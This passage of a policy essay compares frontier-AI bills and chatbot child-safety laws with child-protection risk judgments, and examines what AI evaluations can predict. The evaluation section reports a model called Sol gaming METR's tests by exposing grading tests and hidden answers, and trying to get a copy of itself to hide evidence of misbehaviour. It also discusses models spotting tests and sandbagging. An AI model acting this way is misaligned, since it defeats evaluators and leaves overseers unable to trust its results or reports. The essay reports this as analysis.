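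The figures are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's proposal, however, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend his order afterwards. Anthropic's list also leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

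In June, Anthropic lost its two best products to an order it considered baseless, which illustrates the case for requiring officials to go to a judge first. The company would benefit from that protection. The requirement would also give officials a reason to collect evidence before they act, but it could delay them by days while a model is spreading from computer to computer.

As reported, Anthropic's draft bill would let officials halt a model only when there is an imminent risk of mass death or injury. They would not have to wait for the deaths, so the title of Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* is misleading. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes the better criticism that the power would not cover a model likely to kill a few people or to help with large-scale fraud.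 Other laws deal with many smaller harms, and an emergency power probably should be narrow. But CNA reports that the draft would also override some state laws, including California's, and gaps in the federal power matter more if Congress removes state protections in exchange for it.

### The rewriting in November

The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covered. Trahan began to change the bill after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. Her new outline, released on 19 November, would make the federal law a floor, meaning that state laws with stronger protections for people would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

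*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not published the full text by 29 November.

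A floor would preserve SB 53 and the RAISE Act only where they are stronger than the federal law, and people will disagree about which is stronger. For example, SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act, but it treats any company with $500 million in annual revenue as large, while the federal bill also requires $1 billion of spending. Technology companies don't want to have to satisfy 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for a single national standard and warned that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. His warning about small firms is fair for many AI laws but weak for these, which mostly bind companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

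Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time of that debate on 1 December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Chatbots and children

Companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friend or partner, are at issue in disputes over both child protection and AI. Two deaths shaped the argument in California. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.ai over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the case ended in a settlement. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

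California's legislature passed two bills in response, and Newsom decided on both in October 2025. He signed SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. A company that runs a companion chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, such as referring the user to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

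Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which went much further. The version in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, engaging in sexually explicit conversation, and putting agreement with the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

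AB 1064 would have let the attorney general act on predicted risk, seeking $25,000 for each violation without showing that any child had been harmed. A child, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued only after the child had suffered "actual harm".

Newsom said he supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on these products for minors, who needed to learn to use AI safely. Technology trade groups had also called the bill too broad. Their argument is strong, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm once in a million conversations is still capable of it, and no test could show that a chatbot would never do so. Nearly every chatbot also sometimes flatters its user at the expense of the truth. The bill would also have required companies to determine by 2027 which users were children, so adults might have had to prove their age.

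Every parent is foreseeably capable of hurting a child, so no family could pass a test worded like AB 1064's. A judge who applied that wording to the two-week-old girl would have to remove her even if her father had never hurt anyone. English law instead requires a real possibility of harm.

A child doesn't have the same claim to a chatbot as to her parents, and most children would lose fairly little if a chatbot were taken away. A legislature can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a family court can. Even at a rate of one conversation in a million, a chatbot with millions of users could encourage some child to hurt himself every day.

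Supporters of AB 1064, including the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also had good reason to doubt that notices would be enough, because a teenager can know he is talking to a machine and still become attached to it. Character.ai already displayed a notice above its chats that everything its characters said was made up, and Garcia's son presumably saw it many times.

The legislators were less careful about proof than an English judge would have to be. AB 1064's findings state that chatbots have "already caused documented harms", including suicide, but describe the two boys' cases as allegations. Garcia's case was settled, so no court will decide in it what caused her son's death. Under the rule in Re H, a judge couldn't predict harm from claims like these unless someone proved them. Legislators needn't meet that standard, because they aren't deciding whether one company is to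 blame, but they shouldn't describe an allegation as a documented harm.

A standard between the two bills could have been based on how often a chatbot fails rather than on whether it could fail. For example, a law could require a company to show that its chatbot responds safely in all but a tiny share of simulated conversations with a distressed teenager, and to retest it as conversations get longer. AB 1064's findings mention that safeguards weaken over long conversations, which researchers can measure.

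In November 2025, a month after AB 1064 was vetoed, Character.ai stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The bill might have forced it to make a similar change. No statute required the change, but lawsuits and the threat of new laws surely played a part, so fear of liability can protect children who haven't yet been harmed.

In 2026 Utah legislator Doug Fiefia tried to cover both subjects in one bill, HB 286. It used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan. A developer would also have had to publish a child protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably use it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the White House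 objected. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. The original FRONTIER Act would have left state laws protecting minors in place, so California could also have tried again with a bill like AB 1064 even if Congress had overridden SB 53.

### Which laws can stop a model

The table lists the power to fine a company separately from the power to keep a model from users, because several laws allow fining the company before harm occurs but not restricting the model.

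| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | Could the state restrict a model before harm? | Must harm occur before a fine or damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall it | No |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, through a court injunction | For the main penalties, unless a threat was imminent |
| SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
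| FRONTIER Act | Pending and under revision | Yes, by emergency order | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Proposed to members of Congress | Yes, if a judge agrees | Politico's report doesn't cover fines |
| AB 1064 | Vetoed in 2025 | Yes, for users under 18 | For private suits, but not for the state's penalties |
| SB 243 | In force | Not on the ground that it is dangerous | Yes, for private suits |

California and New York punish companies for failing to disclose a danger but not for releasing a dangerous model. People who want to regulate only after harm has occurred can accept most of this, because a company that tells the truth and keeps its own promises can still sell any model it chooses. For people who want to act on predicted risk, the laws provide information but do very little to restrain companies.

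The distinction isn't absolute. SB 53 makes a company keep to its own framework, so a developer that has promised not to release a certain kind of model could pay a fine for releasing one. Disclosure can also lead to restraint, because an honest report that a model is dangerous would be valuable evidence for a negligence claim or for an official seeking grounds to intervene. In June 2026 the Commerce Department found a way to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without any of the powers proposed since. In practice, the FRONTIER Act might therefore limit what officials already try to do, because it would make them give reasons, meet deadlines and defend their forecast before a judge.

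## What AI evaluations can predict

An official who had to defend a forecast of harm would probably rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. But a high score on a hacking test doesn't show that anyone is likely to be harmed. To predict harm from the score, the official has to make several further assumptions, and evaluations can test only some of them.

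### The steps between a score and a disaster

Suppose a model solves most problems in a hacking test, and officials fear that criminals will use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The shutdown will happen only if every step in the table holds.

| Step | In the hospital's case | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects real ability | The model solved the problems by skill and hadn't seen the answers in training | New problems, and a close look at how the model solved them |
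| The ability carries over to real conditions | The model can also attack a large, untidy network that people are defending | Realistic exercises and trials with human users |
| Someone uses the ability, or the model acts on it | A criminal gets hold of the model and picks this target, or the model attacks without instructions | Crime records, and tests of how the model behaves |
| Defences fail | The developer misses the misuse and the hospital doesn't stop the attack | Testers' attempts to get past the safeguards |
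| Harm follows | The computers stay down long enough to hurt patients | Records of earlier attacks, and experts' estimates |

Most AI evaluations measure what a model can do. A few researchers have studied whether that ability carries over to real work, and developers also test their safeguards and how their models behave. No test can establish beforehand whether a particular gang will attack a hospital, or how many patients would die if it did.

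The chance of a disaster is the product of the chances of the five steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If an official initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that the score reflects real ability, even a perfect test could only double his estimate of the overall risk. If he has to guess the other four chances, and each guess may be three times too high or too low, his answer could be wrong by a factor of 81. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but he couldn't tell whether they had.

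A low score is more conclusive, as it is with tests of biology, provided the testers got the model to do its best.

### Measuring the right thing and predicting the outcome

A test has construct validity if it measures what people think it measures, and predictive validity if its scores forecast the outcome they care about. A gym could accurately measure the strength of the two-week-old girl's father, but a judge couldn't use the figure to predict whether he will injure her. Conversely, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, so shoe size predicts reading ability without measuring it.

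Predictions that rely on a correlation between a test score and an ability fail easily. A developer that trains a model to do well on a particular test may raise its score without improving the ability that used to go with it.

AI researchers have done little checking of either kind. Most evaluations are benchmarks, standard sets of problems on which anyone can score a model. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites Bean and others, who reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity. One way to check a new benchmark is to see whether models that do well on it also do well on an established test of the same thing. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models, points out that researchers have validated few, if any, of the established tests, so a new benchmark may agree with an old one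 that is itself wrong.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans gave 23 models four well-known tests of common sense and eight other tasks that seem to require it, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. They checked whether the common-sense scores helped predict how a family of models they had left out would do on the eight tasks, beyond what the models' size and general ability already predicted.

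The scores helped most with two of the eight tasks, on false beliefs and on the physical plausibility of events. They helped less, or less consistently, with four others, and hardly at all with sarcasm and one other social task. Removing or rewording bad questions in the benchmarks didn't improve the predictions. The models were small by current standards and one task had only 31 questions, so the details may not hold for frontier models.

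Zhu's study used scores from 96 model configurations on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which were meant to resemble paid work. Statistical analysis did not show that those four measured a separate ability. But Zhu could predict a model's score on one of them a little better from several underlying factors than from a single measure of general ability, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. Checking only whether the four benchmarks measured a separate ability would therefore have missed information useful for prediction.

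Both studies predict test scores from other test scores. Neither examined whether higher-scoring models did more harm in use, which is what a regulator would want to know. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a similar gap in evidence about benefits, arguing that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the results people expect when they use AI in schools or hospitals.

### One model, three measurements

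It can be hard to establish even what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

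Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
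| Count it as failure, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Whether an evaluation should count cheating as failure depends on the danger being assessed. If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, it should, because a faked result is no use to a researcher. But a criminal doesn't care whether a model follows the rules, and finding a hidden answer key is itself a kind of hacking. METR's normal practice of counting cheating as failure may therefore understate what Sol could do for a criminal.

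METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it means the independent test's final judgement depended partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

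English councils must prove past facts on the civil standard, which means showing that they are more likely than not to be true. An official who had to prove Sol's ability to the same standard could probably have shown a time horizon of several hours, but not one of several weeks.

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most developers don't currently track or disclose this overlap.

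### From the screen to the laboratory

Two studies of novices, both using models from around mid-2025, show how much answering biology questions can differ from coaching someone in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of hard problems to solve entirely on screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, the AI group also beat experts who had worked without AI.

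The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices must have rejected good answers or asked the wrong questions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

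Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the number of successes equal. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

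The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were more likely to keep their cells alive, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, and did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

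The records of what people asked the models help explain the difference from the screen. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for looking after cells but often suggested the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals, and a novice couldn't easily tell. Four in ten participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, the people with AI thought it less useful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

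The trial was easier than making a weapon because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, ask friends for help and use AI at home. Trained biologists might also benefit more from the models, because they can spot wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and companies have since released much more capable models.

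These results are a good reason not to treat a high biology score as proof that a novice could make a virus. They don't rule out that AI helps novices, and they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap in programming. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project.

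### When a model recognizes a test

A model capable of great harm will cause harm only if someone uses it to do so or it acts harmfully on its own. Testers can do little to predict what criminals will want, but they can put a model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it and see whether it breaks the rule.

Evaluations can predict a model's conduct only if it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model can tell a test from real work, it may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Even an accurate record of its conduct in the test would then be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, so a low score may not mean that it lacks the ability.

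Family courts face a similar problem, because parents may behave differently when they are being observed. A father may be patient during a supervised hour at a contact centre but lose his temper at home. Observation can also make someone look worse, as a psychologist thought it had for the mother in *N (A Child)*. But a court can hear from neighbours, teachers and doctors who saw the family when nobody was assessing it. The nearest equivalent for a model is its record in use, which mostly belongs to the developer.

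OpenAI told METR about incidents of misconduct by Sol inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because it meant that more dangerous tendencies would probably be discovered too. It gave some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

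A bad evaluation result gives a regulator evidence of a problem, but a clean one could come from a safe model or from one that hides its misconduct well. METR thinks that tests before release can't tell these apart, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

### Forecasting an epidemic from a test score

After researchers measure what a model can do, someone still has to estimate how much harm will result. For biological attacks, those estimates come mainly from expert opinion.

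The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study that Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

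| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Every figure in the table is a guess, including the first. The experts had to combine their views on how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many would succeed, whether anyone would stop them and how far the disease would spread. Nobody has a record of similar attacks from which to calculate the answers.

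The estimates also seem inconsistent. The median is slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make influenza (1.25 per cent) than if a model had done well on a test (1.5 per cent), even though the first would put the world much closer to disaster. People may have considered each question separately, or taken the test result as a sign of other abilities. Either way, the difference shouldn't influence a decision.

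The drop from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent with safeguards is more useful, because it shows the experts thought defences mattered about as much as the model's ability. But they assumed the safeguards would work. In the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses from the models, despite the safeguards in place in 2025.

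Most of the experts expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team by April 2025. If the table were reliable, this result should have raised estimates of the risk to about 1.5 per cent. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 people for a later study, after o3's result, their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The groups and definitions of disaster differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may draw different conclusions from a test result than they said they would.

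The later study also provides a rare check on experts' predictions. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Hong's laboratory trial before they came out.

| | Novices who would succeed without AI | Novices who would succeed with AI |
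|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about laboratory work. They may have forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and one trial can't show that forecasters generally predict better than specialists.

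In the two studies, experts expected AI to take much longer than it did to pass a virology test, and to help people in the laboratory much more than it did. An official who relied only on the test forecast would have prepared too late, while one who relied only on the laboratory forecast might have prepared for help that the models of 2025 couldn't give.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the result of the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had said earlier that if a future trial found novices succeeding five times as often with AI, their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. So they thought laboratory skill mattered, but that an epidemic would also depend on much else. The forecasters disagreed widely at first. A quarter of the original group put the risk at 0.005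 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. Parry and colleagues report that the later estimates were much closer together, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate.

### Putting a price on cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the path to harm into parts and estimates each part separately for nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. The researchers think if-then commitments aren't enough on their own, because a company that measures only a model's capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

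For each kind of attack, the expected loss in a year is *N × A × S × D*, where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes, *S* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from a success. For example, if 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $100,000, the expected loss is $10 million. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the loss would rise to about $51 million. Modest help at every stage can therefore greatly increase the total harm.

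Murray and colleagues estimate *S* by dividing an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, and multiplying the chances of completing each one. They then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 flaws in real software.

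The estimates for a world without AI come from police, government and industry data on past attacks, with case studies and experts filling the gaps. The estimates of AI's effect are almost entirely guesswork. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave about 50 estimates for just one kind of attack, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and a human checked its answers for anything implausible.

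Where both humans and the AI made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The humans weren't always careful either. One was given a figure for attackers without AI, and his estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of it.

The researchers made two especially important assumptions. They had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they assumed that scores on technical puzzles could also be used to estimate how much AI helps with phishing. They also assumed that attackers could use all of a model's capabilities, as if the developer's safeguards had already failed.

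In seven of the nine cases, the calculations suggested that the best AI available in late 2025 increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but hope the calculations will help people see which number they disagree about. That is more useful than arguing about whether AI is dangerous in general. If one expert expects AI to double the number of gangs and another expects it to make no difference, they can test their predictions by counting gangs.

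### Where prediction works better

Other researchers have had more success with less ambitious predictions. A developer may publish scores on 40 or more benchmarks when it releases a model, and running an evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take days. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method that predicts a new model's missing scores from those already known. Its errors shrink quickly as more scores become available. Zhu also cites earlier work by Ruan and others, and by Zhou and others, on predicting how models will do on new tasks.

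Such predictions work because a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. A model's release date also accounted for about half the variation in its general ability. A regulator could use this to estimate roughly what next year's models will score and start preparing. METR used similar reasoning when it fell back on the long-term trend to judge Sol.

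This is good evidence that AI progress is at least partly predictable. But a method that is accurate for most models may miss an unusual one, which is the kind a regulator most needs to know about. A predicted score also has the same weaknesses as a real one. Someone who had known in 2024 exactly how well o3 would score on virology tests would still have known very little about how many novices could produce a virus.

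The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance and often overstate how useful AI systems are in practice. It describes the beginnings of an "evaluation science", which would hold tests to stricter standards so that their results apply outside the test. Weidinger and others proposed such a science in 2025. The California report accepted a broad range of evidence partly because, as Bommasani and colleagues wrote, AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science.

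### Why nobody can check the forecasts of catastrophe

No one can check a prediction that an AI model will cause a catastrophe against past cases, because there have been none. By contrast, the designers of Hello Baby, the Pittsburgh tool for newborns, could check its warnings against what later happened to thousands of children.

A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger. If each new model carried the same independent chance of causing a disaster, developers would have to release about 3,000 models without one before anybody could be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below one in 1,000. After *n* releases without a disaster, the chance can be put below only about 3/*n* with the same confidence. Frontier developers have released far fewer than 3,000 models, and the newest differ so much from the oldest that the early releases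 may be little evidence of whether the newest are safe.

Precautions make the record even harder to interpret. If no novice ever makes a weapon with Claude Opus 4, we won't know whether the safeguards Anthropic added in 2025 worked or the danger was never there. Child protection agencies similarly can't tell whether a baby they removed would have been harmed at home, but they can learn something from the thousands they leave there.

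Aviation's numerical risk limits are easier to check. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can support a figure like that by testing parts separately and calculating how they fail together, and airlines fly enough to reveal serious errors. Koessler and colleagues want AI regulators to define acceptable risk too, but think risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine regulators' decisions. They recommend using the estimates to help choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then relying mainly on capability tests.

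Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that reliable ways to estimate AI risk were lacking. They also thought companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

Unlike catastrophes, fraud and ransomware attacks are common enough that researchers could score models before release, wait a year and check whether the models with higher scores were used in more crimes per million users. They would need developers' records and would have to adjust for differences in who uses each model. A regulator could then know how predictive a high fraud score is, much as Pittsburgh does for a high Hello Baby score.

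Researchers can also test the early steps towards a catastrophe without waiting for one. Hong's trial did this for laboratory skill. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected beforehand show how far off experts were. The median forecaster expected about 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. A much higher figure would be a serious warning, even though nobody could say exactly how many deaths to expect.

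Such trials are slow, however. Hong's ran for eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running.

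## What each kind of mistake costs and who pays

Officials may have to decide what to do about a model before anyone has finished a trial like Hong's, with only a rough probability of harm to go on. How high that probability must be depends on the action they are considering. A small chance that a child will be badly hurt is a poor reason to take her from her parents, but it may be a good reason for weekly home visits.

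### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose a loss of size *L* will occur with probability *p* unless someone acts. The expected loss is then *pL*. A measure that costs *c* and prevents a share *e* of the loss brings the expected total to *c + p(1 − e)L*. That is lower than *pL* when *c* is less than *peL*, so the measure is worth taking when

*p > c / (eL)*

The cost *c* includes money and any harm the measure itself does. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this rule never forbids every option, because it compares *c* with the harm the measure is meant to prevent.

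In the earlier example of a screening tool, a flagged child has a 7.5 per cent chance of serious injury. The other figures here are invented. A serious injury is a loss of 10 units. Removing the child causes a loss of 1 unit, mostly through distress, and prevents 90 per cent of the loss from injury. Regular home visits with practical support cause a loss of 0.2 units and prevent half of the loss from injury.

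| Option | Worth taking above | Expected total cost at 7.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | 0.75 |
| Supported home visits | 4 per cent | 0.575 |
| Removal | 11 per cent | 1.075 |

If a council removed 1,000 children like this one, it would prevent about 68 of the 75 injuries they would otherwise suffer, but the removals would cost 1,000 units and save 675. Visits would prevent about 38 injuries, costing 200 units and saving 375.

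So the same forecast can be good enough to justify a visit but not removal, and anyone who says a prediction is too uncertain to act on needs to specify which action. Waiting until harm is more likely than not would make sense only for a measure that costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, and by these figures removal costs about a ninth as much as that loss.

The 11 per cent threshold compares removal with doing nothing. A council that can offer visits should also compare removal with visits. Removal costs 0.8 units more than visits and prevents 4 more units of a 10-unit injury, so it is the better choice only when the risk of injury is above 20 per cent. A council that had closed its visiting service might therefore be right to remove a child with a 15 per cent risk, while a better-funded council that still offers visits should leave her at home.

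### What removal does to children

Economists have tried to measure how much removal from home harms a child. They can't just compare children in foster care with children at home, because foster children mostly come from more dangerous families. Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, avoided this problem by studying Illinois, where investigators in each local team generally took new cases in turn. Whether a family got a strict or a lenient investigator was therefore largely a matter of chance.

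Suppose strict investigators remove 30 of every 100 children and lenient ones remove 24, and two more of every 100 children seen by strict investigators later appear in juvenile court. If the families are otherwise alike, the six extra removals must have caused the two extra court cases, so removal raised those six children's chance of going to court by about 33 percentage points. The method measures the effect only on children about whom investigators might disagree, not on those in such obvious danger that any investigator would remove them.

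Doyle studied children aged five to 15 whose families received welfare benefits. He estimated that foster care raised a borderline child's chance of juvenile delinquency by 35 percentage points, in a group where 17 per cent became delinquent. It also seemed to raise teenage births and to lower average earnings in early adulthood by $1,296 a quarter. *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2008) found that borderline children placed in foster care were two to three times as likely as those who were not to enter the criminal justice system in adulthood.

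The first study's estimates are very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for delinquency runs from about 8 to 62 percentage points, and the estimated loss of earnings is larger than the whole group's average quarterly earnings of $1,044. Doyle advised caution about the size of the effects and concluded that large benefits from removal were unlikely for these children. He added that agencies might accept more delinquency in exchange for a small reduction in serious abuse, which he couldn't measure well.

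*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) applied the same method to 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren in Michigan between 2008 and 2016 and found nearly the opposite result. Among borderline children, foster care reduced the chance of later confirmed maltreatment by 56 per cent. Those placed also attended school about ten more days a year, and their maths scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, although the maths result was only weakly significant. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that placement in Michigan also substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions.

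Children in foster care did no better than the others in the first year. Their gains appeared several years later, when most were back with their parents. Gross and Baron think the most likely explanation is that the parents had changed. Social workers had helped them with problems such as addiction and housing, and a judge had to approve the child's return. Adults who had mistreated a child were also less likely to mistreat any child later if the first child had entered foster care.

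Foster care differed greatly between the two states. Children in Illinois typically stayed in care over two years longer than those in Michigan, and 45 per cent of them lived in three or more homes, compared with 31 per cent in Michigan. Between the two periods, national policy also increased the pressure to shorten placements and to use relatives as carers. Gross and Baron found less evidence that the children themselves differed. Both findings may well be right about their own time and place, in which case the harm from removal depends heavily on where the child goes next.

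The level of risk that justifies removal depends heavily on how much of the loss removal prevents and how much harm foster care does. If removal prevents 56 per cent of the loss instead of 90, and still does 1 unit of harm, it is justified when the risk is above 18 per cent. If stable foster care reduces that harm to 0.3 units, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. If bad foster care raises it to 3 units, the threshold rises to 54 per cent. A judge who knows exactly how dangerous a father is could still make the wrong decision because she has misjudged the foster system.

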